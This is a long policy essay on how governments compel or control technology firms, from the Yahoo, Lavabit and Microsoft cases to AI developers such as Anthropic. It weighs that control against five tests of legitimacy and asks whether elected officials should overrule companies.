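In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help monitor people abroad under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the orders violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008. Yahoo's lawyers recall in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that they could not read the ruling until four days later and were not allowed to take notes. They say they received a copy on 5 May, and that the government demanded an answer the same day.

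Yahoo asked to put off complying until it had appealed. The government responded by seeking fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The fines would have reached about $26 million in the first four weeks and another $420 million, roughly Yahoo's profit for 2008, in the next four. The court refused to suspend its order, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo lost the appeal in August.

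Yahoo did win one important point when both courts rejected the government's argument that the company could not raise its customers' rights. Accepting it would have left almost nobody able to challenge the programme, since the customers did not know about it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the law that Congress passed that July also gave companies an explicit right to challenge directives, and required the surveillance court to approve the rules for handling messages as well as those for choosing targets. Congress acted before the appeal ruling, so Yahoo's case cannot fully explain these changes.

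The government also used Yahoo's defeat to persuade other companies to hand over data. With the court's permission, officials showed them documents from the case, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo had argued its case without seeing much of the evidence. Until August 2014, its lawyers had not seen the government's classified file, which included an earlier ruling on the procedures they were contesting.

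Yahoo's in-house lawyer said the company fought the case because it was the right thing to do. She was not neutral, but the case was secret, so it is hard to explain as a way to attract customers.

### Closing the company

Ladar Levison owned Lavabit, an encrypted email service with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who was writing to one user and when, but not the contents of the messages. The court sealed the user's name, but an error in documents released in 2016 revealed that it was Edward Snowden.

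Lavabit encrypted all its connections with five pairs of keys. The FBI wanted the private keys to pick out Snowden's traffic, but the same keys could have decrypted everyone else's. Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, or whenever his schedule allowed. The government wanted the data immediately and would have had no way to check what he sent. His offer would have protected the other users, but it was too slow to replace live monitoring.

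A judge ordered Levison to surrender Lavabit's encryption keys by 2 August. Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout in tiny, largely illegible type. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison provided usable keys and shut Lavabit down. By then the government had lost six weeks of data, according to *In Re* (2014), the Fourth Circuit appeals court's decision upholding the penalty. *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* notes that the court did not decide whether the law requires a company to hand over its keys, because Levison had not properly raised the issue in the lower court.

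So the government got the keys to a service that no longer carried any messages. Levison had resisted successfully in a sense, but at the cost of his business and his customers' email. Schneier (2013), in *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, pointed out that only an owner can do this. If Mark Zuckerberg had tried to close Facebook rather than answer secret demands for data, he argued, the company would have fired him. (Zuckerberg controls most of Facebook's votes, so he is a poor example, but the point holds for most chief executives.)

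### Giving up the keys

Levison had to surrender his keys because he held them, whereas with end-to-end encryption only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot decrypt a message even if a court orders it to. WhatsApp finished switching about a billion users to this system in 2016. Popular Science's *Default end-to-end encryption is finally coming to Messenger and Facebook* reported that Facebook Messenger began making it the default in December 2023. Elmar Weber's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today* (2026) describes how Google and Apple began extending it, also by default, to messages between Android phones and iPhones in May 2026.

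Encryption obstructs far more wiretaps in the United States than it did a decade ago. In 2015, only seven state and six federal wiretaps encountered it, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). In 2025, 525 did, and investigators could not decrypt the messages in 486 of them, according to the U.S. Courts. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that year, so encryption defeated investigators, at least in part, in more than a quarter of them. The true effect could be larger, because police have little reason to request a wiretap that they expect to be useless. However, a wiretap can still capture ordinary calls, and encryption rarely hides who contacted whom.

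Companies can also reverse these decisions. Three days before Google and Apple's announcement, Instagram removed the optional end-to-end encryption it had introduced in 2023. Its owner, Meta, said few people used it. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) counters that low use was predictable because users had to turn it on themselves and it was available only in some regions. There is no sign that a government forced the change, but removing encryption let Instagram read messages again, and the police can demand whatever a company can read. Default encryption is probably safer from removal, since a company would have to take it away from everybody.

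### Going to Congress

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland, arguing that a US warrant did not apply there. It won on appeal in 2016. Microsoft was unusually well placed to bring the case because it kept most customers' data near where they lived and could easily tell which emails were abroad. Google and Facebook moved data around the world so freely that a rule based on where data was stored would have been much harder for them to follow.

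Microsoft's victory in court lasted until March 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data they control wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft and other large companies had supported the Act and gained some influence over it. The Act also gave them a limited way to object when an order conflicts with foreign law.

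Public support can help too. When Apple fought the FBI over the San Bernardino phone in 2016, its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter to customers, and almost half of Americans took Apple's side. But companies lobby for their own interests, and in 2017 internet providers persuaded Congress to remove rules protecting their customers' privacy, with support from Google, Facebook, Twitter and Amazon.

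### Whether states will control AI developers

People who forecast soft nationalization expect governments to take control of frontier AI developers gradually, without buying them. Their argument requires that governments treat AI as a matter of national security and have decisive power over companies in their territory, and that those companies cannot leave or refuse.

The events of 2026 strongly support the first premise. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards tighter control: a model with dangerous abilities, an advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from a rival such as China. The first of these had arguably happened by June, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. The NSA was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks,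 which suggests some military dependence as well.

A government can treat AI as a security matter and still leave developers alone. If officials mainly fear losing to China, they may decide that controls would slow domestic companies. The Trump administration restricted Fable 5 in June and exempted open models from its review framework in August, and it could defend both decisions on security grounds.

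Washington can stop a product quickly, as it did when Anthropic disabled Fable within hours of receiving a letter. It has had less success making an unwilling developer supply one. The Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems, but it did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits. China has more power to compel its companies, but The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the experiments that make a laboratory valuable.

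Rozenshtein's second technique also works differently for AI. A messaging company resists by making sure it has nothing useful to hand over. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is to publish its model's weights, after which no order can withdraw the copies. This would defeat a government that wanted to restrict the model, but it would help one that wanted to use the model for surveillance, because the government could run its own copy without asking the developer.

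### A company divided between two states

The Dutch government limited a foreign owner's control over the chipmaker Nexperia without taking any shares. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block or reverse important decisions at Nexperia for a year. He said that poor management threatened to move vital technology and production out of Europe. A week later, at the request of some of Nexperia's own managers, an Amsterdam court confirmed the suspension of the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

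American policy had increased the pressure. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024, and a day before the Dutch order it extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

On 4 October, China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. About 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the step that turns a bare chip into a usable part. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China began allowing exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

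Wingtech did not get its company back, because the court's measures were separate from the minister's order. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to its main Chinese factory, and the Chinese subsidiary had told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands.

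Each government controlled the part of Nexperia on its own territory, and neither part worked well without the other. Karremans had legal authority over the headquarters but could not make a factory in Guangdong ship chips. American AI developers are less exposed, because they can keep their weights, staff and many of their data centres in the United States. But they rely on chips from Taiwan and materials from China. If Washington used its control of a developer to harm another government, that government could retaliate through those suppliers.

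### The technopolar objection

The political scientist Ian Bremmer doubts that governments hold decisive power. He describes a "technopolar" world, in which a few technology companies shape events that states once decided. His example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025) is Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to guide an attack on Russian ships, Musk refused, and Bremmer writes that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind.

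This shows that a company can make a military decision for a government, but it is weaker evidence that a company can defy its own government. Musk later said he would have turned the service on if the US president had ordered it, and there is no public record of such an order. The Pentagon has since signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. Chatham House, a British think tank, also argues that accounts of corporate power overlook what states still do, such as India's internet shutdowns and American controls on chip exports.

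By 2025 Bremmer had revised his view. Governments had fought back with export bans and industrial policy, and some technology leaders had gone from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it. He feared that state and corporate power would merge, and pointed to Musk, who had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and then received sweeping authority over the federal government.

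Within weeks of that article, the two men fell out. Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk said that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not cancel the contracts either, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewing them found most of them vital. This looks more like mutual dependence than capture. The events of 2026 also suggest that being close to the government does not let a company do as it likes. OpenAI was on far better terms with the administration than Anthropic, but it still restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 when officials asked.

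### Leaving or refusing

A company can leave a foreign market much more easily than its home country. Google stopped running its censored search engine in mainland China in 2010, and Apple withdrew an encryption feature from Britain in 2025, but both kept their headquarters and most of their business. An American AI developer that tried to move abroad would have to export its model weights, which the Commerce Department has a strong legal claim to control. It could not take its data centres, and its investors and staff might not follow. Security agencies in its new host country could also make similar demands.

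A developer that stays still depends on its suppliers. Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing, reportedly gave the warning about Fable. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become something like regulators of frontier AI, because developers need them to train and run models. A government that cannot persuade a developer could therefore pressure the developer's cloud provider, which has other customers and less reason to fight.

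Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, survived the government's response and won much of its case in California, so the third premise is false if it means that no company can refuse. But although Anthropic kept its own models from being used in ways it opposed, it could not stop the Pentagon from turning to developers that had not raised the same concerns.

A refusal by all the leading developers would be far more effective than a refusal by one, because the government would have to bargain, use a weaker model or try to compel them. But each company would have to trust the others not to take the contract, and a formal agreement between competitors to refuse a customer could violate antitrust law, which the same government enforces.

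## What makes state control of a firm legitimate

People may call power legitimate because its subjects accept it, because the law allows it, or because there are good reasons for it. A government can have any one of these without the others. From 1945, for example, American telegraph executives gave the government copies of their customers' messages because the Army had asked, although their own lawyers had advised that this was illegal. The executives accepted the government's power, but their acceptance did not make it lawful or show that it was justified.

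The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. They may believe in it because the regime is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legal rules. Social scientists find this definition useful because such belief makes a regime more stable than self-interest or habit would. But the definition is a poor guide to secret power. Before 2013, Google's customers could neither accept nor reject the taps on its data links because they had never heard of them.

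Philosophers more often use "legitimacy" for a standard that power has to meet. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit separates this standard from justice. In his view, a state is just if the order it imposes protects everyone from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. So a government can do the right thing illegitimately. If Claude Fable 5 was dangerous in June 2026, somebody should have taken it off the market, but the Commerce Secretary's way of doing so could still have been wrong.

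A government order can be lawful without being legitimate. If a parliament passed a law that let a minister read anyone's messages without giving a reason, the minister's orders would be lawful, and might even be popular, but nobody would have shown that they were justified.

### Five tests

The first test is legal authority, which means that officials should be able to point to a rule that gives them the power they are using. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described what such a rule must be like. He imagined a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides each case without general rules, keeps his rules secret, or applies them to past conduct. His rules are unclear, contradict one another, demand the impossible, or change constantly, and his officials ignore them. Fuller thought a system that failed completely in any one of these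 ways would not be law. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a wicked regime could satisfy all eight requirements, much as a poisoner can be methodical. Hart seems right, so legal authority cannot be the only test.

The leading American case on legal authority, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), also concerned control of private firms. That April, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that weapons production for the Korean War would continue. The government did not take ownership. The companies' presidents ran the mills under Sawyer's directions, and shareholders could still receive dividends. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution,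 and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and had rejected the idea.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories, as Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarises. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has said nothing either way, the president acts in a "zone of twilight".

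Publicity, the second test, requires that people can find out what power the state claims over them and how it uses that power. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Jackson had a more practical complaint about the steel seizure, that "the parties affected cannot learn the limit of their rights". Officials need not announce every action, though. The rules on search warrants are public, but the police do not warn a suspect before a search. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in a 1999 article that a government may keep a particular action secret if the public has had the chance to debate whether such actions should be secret.

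Proportionality grew out of German courts' efforts to restrain the Prussian police in the nineteenth century. Judges in many countries now ask whether a measure has an important aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. In 2009, for example, the British Treasury banned the country's financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2013 because the Treasury had not justified singling out one bank for a risk that comparable banks also posed, and had not given Bank Mellat a chance to respond before imposing the ban.

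Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision before someone independent, comes from Pettit's earlier book *Republicanism* (1997). He argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any moment without having to answer for it. Power is arbitrary, in his sense, if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of the people subject to it. A minister who could close Heron, the invented messaging firm, whenever he liked would have arbitrary power over it even if he never used that power, and Heron would take care not to annoy him. An independent court that could overrule the minister would change this, even if nobody sued.

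The last test is whether a firm can get a remedy for harm. English lawyers have long held that every right needs a remedy, and Chief Justice John Marshall repeated the principle in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). A court can stop a measure, reverse its effects or award compensation, but a ruling does little for a firm that has already lost its customers. The justices in *Youngstown* decided the case early partly because past rulings made it doubtful that the steel companies could recover money for an unlawful seizure.

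### The tests applied to six cases

| | Legal authority | Publicity | Proportionality | Contestability | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Yes | Partly | Disputed | By the company | Little |
| UK technical capability notice | Probably | Little | Doubtful | Partly | Possible, but slow |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic | Courts disagree | Yes | Only in part | Yes, afterwards | Partly |
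| Fable directive | Doubtful | Partly | Probably not | Little | Little |
| Unpublished review framework | Only if voluntary | No | Unknown | No | No |
| MUSCULAR | A president's order | No | Probably not | No | No |

Many of these entries are debatable. Companies that obey Section 702 directives are still obeying an act of Congress, even though the section has lapsed. British law provides for technical capability notices, but the tribunal has not yet ruled on the one given to Apple. Hegseth has won under one statute and lost under the other.

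If using a model were an export, the Fable directive would belong in Jackson's strongest category, where the president acts with Congress's authorization. But the Commerce Department's own past advice suggests that using a model is not an export. MUSCULAR, the tapping of Google's and Yahoo's data links, rested on an executive order. Its defenders can argue that Congress knew it had left most spying abroad to the president, which would at worst put the project in Jackson's "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. No statute supports the review framework for new AI models, so it is lawful only if developers really can decline it.

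Hegseth's designation does well on publicity, because he announced it and the litigation exposed the memo behind it. The Fable directive also became public, but the letter gave no reasons. The British notice rests on a published statute, but the contents of the notice are still secret. The review framework is unpublished, and De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told its civilian AI testing centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

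Proportionality is the hardest test to apply because the government usually holds the evidence. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is good evidence that the programme is useful, but it does not show how much the government would lose under the milder measure that critics want, which is to require a court order before the FBI can search for Americans' messages.

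It seems doubtful that the notice to Apple is proportionate, because to reach a few suspects it takes strong encryption away from everyone in Britain who wants it. The Pentagon could reasonably stop using Claude, but it had no comparable reason to forbid its contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The administration says it tried persuasion before imposing the Fable controls, which counts in its favour, but a narrower order was probably available. MUSCULAR was probably not proportionate either, because it collected data far more indiscriminately than legal orders did, though it may also have revealed targets that those orders would have missed. Outsiders cannot judge whether the review framework is proportionate without knowing what officials ask for besides the 30-day test of a dangerous model, which sounds modest in itself.

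A company can challenge a Section 702 directive, as Yahoo did under the law that preceded Section 702, but the people whose messages it hands over normally never find out. Apple can take its notice to a tribunal but cannot attend the closed part of the hearing. Anthropic could contest its designation in two courts, but only after the damage had begun. The Fable directive would have been harder for it to challenge, because Congress exempted export controls from the statute under which courts normally review agencies' decisions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but the directive lasted only 18 days.

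Compensation is scarce in all six cases. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her only 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but American law seldom lets a firm recover damages from the government for an unlawful order of this kind. The British tribunal can cancel a notice and award compensation, but British customers will have gone without the feature for more than two years by the time it rules on Apple's notice. Google and Yahoo had to remedy MUSCULAR themselves by encrypting their links.

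The review framework is far less demanding of a company than the Fable directive was, but it does worse on nearly every test of legitimacy. When a scheme is voluntary, the government makes no formal decision that a court could review, so it doesn't have to state its reasons.

### Secrecy and speed

Officials can reply that these tests suit a tax office better than an intelligence service. Suspects may change apps if the government confirms which ones it can read. A developer that knows the questions in a hacking test can train its model to pass. A six-week hearing would also end too late to stop an attack that takes an afternoon.

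Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives this reply some support. Raz thought authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Suppose Lodestar, the invented AI developer, has good reason not to release a model that could shut down hospitals. If the NSA knows much more than Lodestar about what foreign hackers can do, Lodestar may act best on that reason by obeying the NSA without an explanation, as a patient takes a doctor's advice.

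But a patient can find out whether the doctor is qualified. Raz's condition depends on the agency really being more reliable, and a firm cannot know this if the agency's record is secret too. Officials do not always know more than the firm, as the technical errors in the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic showed.

Speed is the easier half of the objection to answer. Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court that one statutory procedure for seizing property was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The majority did not accept this excuse, though some of its members were more sympathetic to emergencies than Justice Hugo Black. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion, and Justice Tom Clark thought the president could act alone in a grave crisis if Congress had set no procedure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, pointed to more than 108,000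 American casualties in Korea. Even so, the Court decided the case 55 days after the seizure.

A government can therefore act first and meet most of the tests soon afterwards. De Mooy would set a maximum length for every model review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to hold it longer and gave written reasons. Officials could still respond to emergencies, but they could not delay a release indefinitely without explanation.

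Secrecy is a harder problem, because nobody can contest a decision afterwards if they don't know about it. But governments can often publish a rule and keep its application secret. De Mooy points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules stated the encryption key length or chip performance that brought a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The review framework could do the same. Only details such as targets, sources, methods and unrepaired flaws need to stay secret.

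### How well the substitutes work

Governments have tried to make up for secrecy with closed courts, cleared lawyers, inspectors and delayed publication. The American surveillance court approves applications less readily than its reputation implies. The Justice Department reports that the court received 257 proposed applications for individual surveillance or searches in 2025. By the court system's count, judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely, so they changed or refused almost four in ten. The department counts eight modifications, but it includes only final applications for electronic surveillance, so how strict the court looks depends heavily on what is counted. Neither count covers Section 702 targets.

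A closed court has a more serious weakness when it hears only the government. From 2006 the surveillance court repeatedly allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, under a law covering records relevant to an investigation. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme, civil-liberties lawyers challenged it in open court, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised it. For years nobody had argued the other side in front of the surveillance court, though its judges were not obviously less able than the appeals judges.

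Congress tried to fix this in 2015 by providing for outside advisers, known as amici, who can see secret material and argue before the surveillance court. The 2024 law requires amici to take part in every annual Section 702 certification, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Since 1997, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates to represent people who are not allowed to see the evidence. After reading the evidence, an advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. If the secret evidence places a man in a particular city on a particular day, his passport might prove it wrong, but the advocate cannot ask him for it. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under severe anti-terrorism restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

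Firms face the same problem when the evidence is technical. A cleared lawyer reading the Pentagon's memo might have missed errors that an engineer at Anthropic would have spotted at once. Cleared advocates seem most useful on points of law, and a firm needs at least a summary of the factual claims against it.

Judges who can see the secret material can also find that the secrecy was unnecessary. In the Bank Mellat case, the UK Supreme Court held a closed hearing for the first time. Its president, Lord Neuberger, wrote afterwards that nothing in the secret judgment the court had examined could have affected the outcome.

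Inspectors can look at a whole programme instead of waiting for a case. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members can read classified files, reported that the telephone-records programme lacked a sound legal basis and that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. The board also played a major role in exposing violations of Section 702, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The FBI has admitted improperly searching Section 702 data for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested in the 2020 racial-justice protests.

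That board barely functions now. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Without the three members it needs for a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue approved work (The Record). A judge ruled that May that two of the removals were illegal, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling while the government appealed. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in another case that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). James (2026) still urged the appeals court in November to side with the two members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*), but the Supreme Court's decision makes a ruling in their favor much less likely.

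In April 2026 the board's staff issued a report that largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' information. Civil-liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one sympathetic member. The warning could be correct, but readers have less reason to trust inspectors' approval when the president can remove inspectors who disapprove.

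Other American watchdogs are in a similar position. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. The Senate confirmed a group of oversight and workforce officials in August 2026, but several were to lead agencies that the administration had shrunk or otherwise weakened (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*). Inspectors can do more when their positions are secure. In 2019 Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, said that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had handled some intercepted data in a way that was "undoubtedly unlawful". But he learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it, years after people inside the service had noticed it.

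Publishing secret court decisions after a delay is the least burdensome safeguard and the easiest to postpone. The surveillance court approved Section 702 certifications on 18 March 2025, and the government published the decision on 12 September, almost six months into a one-year approval, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The court's March 2026 order was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Congress let the statute lapse and began arguing about how to restore it while the public could not read the latest judicial decision on how the programme works. A fixed publication deadline, which only a judge could extend, would help.

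### Users without a vote

Suppose 24 million of Heron's 30 million users live abroad, and its home government orders it to hand over their messages under a published law that a court has approved. Those 24 million users had no say in the law. Section 702 is an extreme case because it lets the US government target only foreigners abroad, and even the court orders that campaigners want would protect only Americans' messages.

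Statists hold that a government has to justify its power mainly to its own people. Michael Blake argues that because a state forces its residents to obey its laws, it owes them reasons that it does not owe to strangers. Thomas Nagel adds that a state makes its laws in its citizens' name. American constitutional law comes close to this view. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant.

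On the statist view, foreign users should ask their own governments for help. This seems to have worked when American officials objected to the notice Britain served on Apple. But it would work much less well for Kenyans, whose government has far less to bargain with.

Cosmopolitans start from individuals instead. Allen Buchanan argues that political power is legitimate only if it meets a minimum standard of justice, above all by protecting basic human rights, and that this standard also covers how a state treats outsiders. Two European courts have moved in this direction, though neither suggested that foreigners should be able to vote. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the constitution's protection of private communications also limits German spying on foreigners abroad. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had to respect the privacy of two men living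 outside the country if it intercepted their messages on British territory.

Coercion seems too narrow a basis for the statist view. An analyst who secretly reads a Kenyan woman's email wrongs her as much as if she lived in Ohio. But the analyst does not force her to do anything, so on Blake's principle the analyst's government might owe her no justification. The statist view is more convincing about withholding a product. Foreigners have no general right to buy an American AI model, and the US government may put its own citizens' safety first when it decides what to export. Even then, a Toronto hospital that depends on a model has a fair claim to some warning before losing access.

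In practice, foreigners' protection from US surveillance depends largely on bargaining power. The European Union can restrict transfers of personal data to the United States, which American companies badly need, so in 2022 President Biden created the Data Protection Review Court to review complaints about surveillance. Europeans can use it, but they are told only that the court either found no violation or ordered a suitable fix, not which. According to Just Security, the EU also relied substantially on independent reports by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to conclude that Europeans' data was safe. When the EU's General Court upheld the data agreement in September 2025, the board had only one member left. Only people from places designated by the US Attorney General, namely the EU and a few other European countries, can use the complaint procedure, so a Kenyan under the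 same surveillance cannot.

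## Whether elected governments should overrule firms

An order can pass every test of legitimacy and still strike the company that receives it as wrong. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, thinks elected officials should then have the last word. He told reporters in February 2026 that letting one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). The argument has three premises:

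1. Choices about a powerful technology bind everyone.
2. Only an elected government has a mandate to make them.
3. A firm that refuses the government puts its own judgement in place of the public's.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, defend the first two. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a typical person. It would change everyone's life, and a few people at very few companies are deciding to build it. Companies can invite the public's views, but they still choose which questions to ask, and Lazar and Pascal expect investors' billions to determine the agenda in the end.

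Lazar and Pascal worry about companies that go ahead, whereas Michael complained about one that held back. The first premise fits their case much better than his. If Lodestar, the invented developer, releases a model that can shut down hospitals, strangers suffer the damage, but if it declines to sell that model to an army, the army has one fewer supplier. So people can consistently want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release but not to force a company to help the government. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked supporters of government control of AI for opposing it once the Pentagon tried it. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) replies that he could let a fire chief close streets for safety and still object if the chief closed them to collect bribes.

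### What a mandate covers

Michael described the democratic process as one in which Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations "and people comply". On that account, a company must obey the law, but no law required Anthropic to sell Claude without limits; "any lawful use" was Hegseth's contracting policy. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress has required some reports on military AI but has not decided which uses are acceptable.

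Michael could reply that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and that Congress cannot vote on every contract. That is a good defence of the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers, but it does little to justify punishing a supplier it has rejected. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's takeover of the steel mills even though he had won an election.

Michael also said that the country's surveillance laws had already gone through the democratic process. Pirate Wires quotes Amodei's answer that the law has not "caught up" with AI and that developers see the technology first. That is a good reason for Congress to listen to him, but knowing about a danger early does not entitle him to decide how the country responds. However, voters have not approved Hegseth's view of what old surveillance laws allow the government to do with a new technology.

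### Whether declining to sell is a form of rule

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argues that even a contract term against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that enforced the term would have a say in those decisions. Rozenshtein similarly argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions the plane could fly.

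Wiblin answers that Luckey confuses governing with choosing one's own work, and that it is countries such as China and North Korea that claim the right to make offers nobody can refuse. Who is right depends on what control the company keeps after any sale. A company that refuses to sell leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. One that sells with a fixed, written limit has proposed a term that the buyer can reject. But a company that interprets the limit during an operation, or can switch the product off, has some power over the operation.

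Anthropic denies having used its limits that way. In a statement that The Republic quotes, it said it had never objected to particular operations or tried to restrict use "in an ad hoc manner". But if, as Michael claims, the Department would have had to call for exceptions, Anthropic might have used its limits that way later. A contract could remove most of this problem by defining each limit in advance and forbidding the supplier to suspend service without notice. Wiblin says Anthropic's contract already prevented a sudden cut-off.

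Rozenshtein also offers a hypothetical to test views of the dispute that depend on disliking Trump. In it, a different president in 2029 wants AI for processing asylum claims or enforcing civil rights, and Elon Musk's company xAI refuses to support this. Rozenshtein thinks the president should be able to drop xAI, just as Hegseth could drop Anthropic. He thinks companies may refuse work they find objectionable and lose the business, but neither side may force the other to work with it.

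### One supplier, or no elections

That solution works only if the government can find another supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access. When a company is the only supplier, its refusal comes much closer to governing, because it determines what the state can do. If only Lodestar's model could find the flaws in a country's power grid, and Lodestar would not let the grid's operator use it, the public would have to live with a decision made by people it could not vote out.

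A legislature would then have a strong case for making Lodestar sell at a fair price, much as many countries oblige a monopoly water company to serve every household. The case is weaker when the government wants the product for killing or spying, because it would be forcing Lodestar's staff to take part in something they may think gravely wrong. A government can also avoid the problem by keeping several suppliers. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but only fairly briefly. It had awarded contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI in the same summer as Anthropic's, and it said it had stopped using Claude within seven months of the ban.

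In a state without free elections, the second premise fails. Google did not override any mandate from Chinese voters when it stopped censoring its search engine in 2010. A company in such a state still has good reason to obey food-safety rules, because they protect people regardless of who wrote them, but it has no democratic reason to help the police find dissidents.

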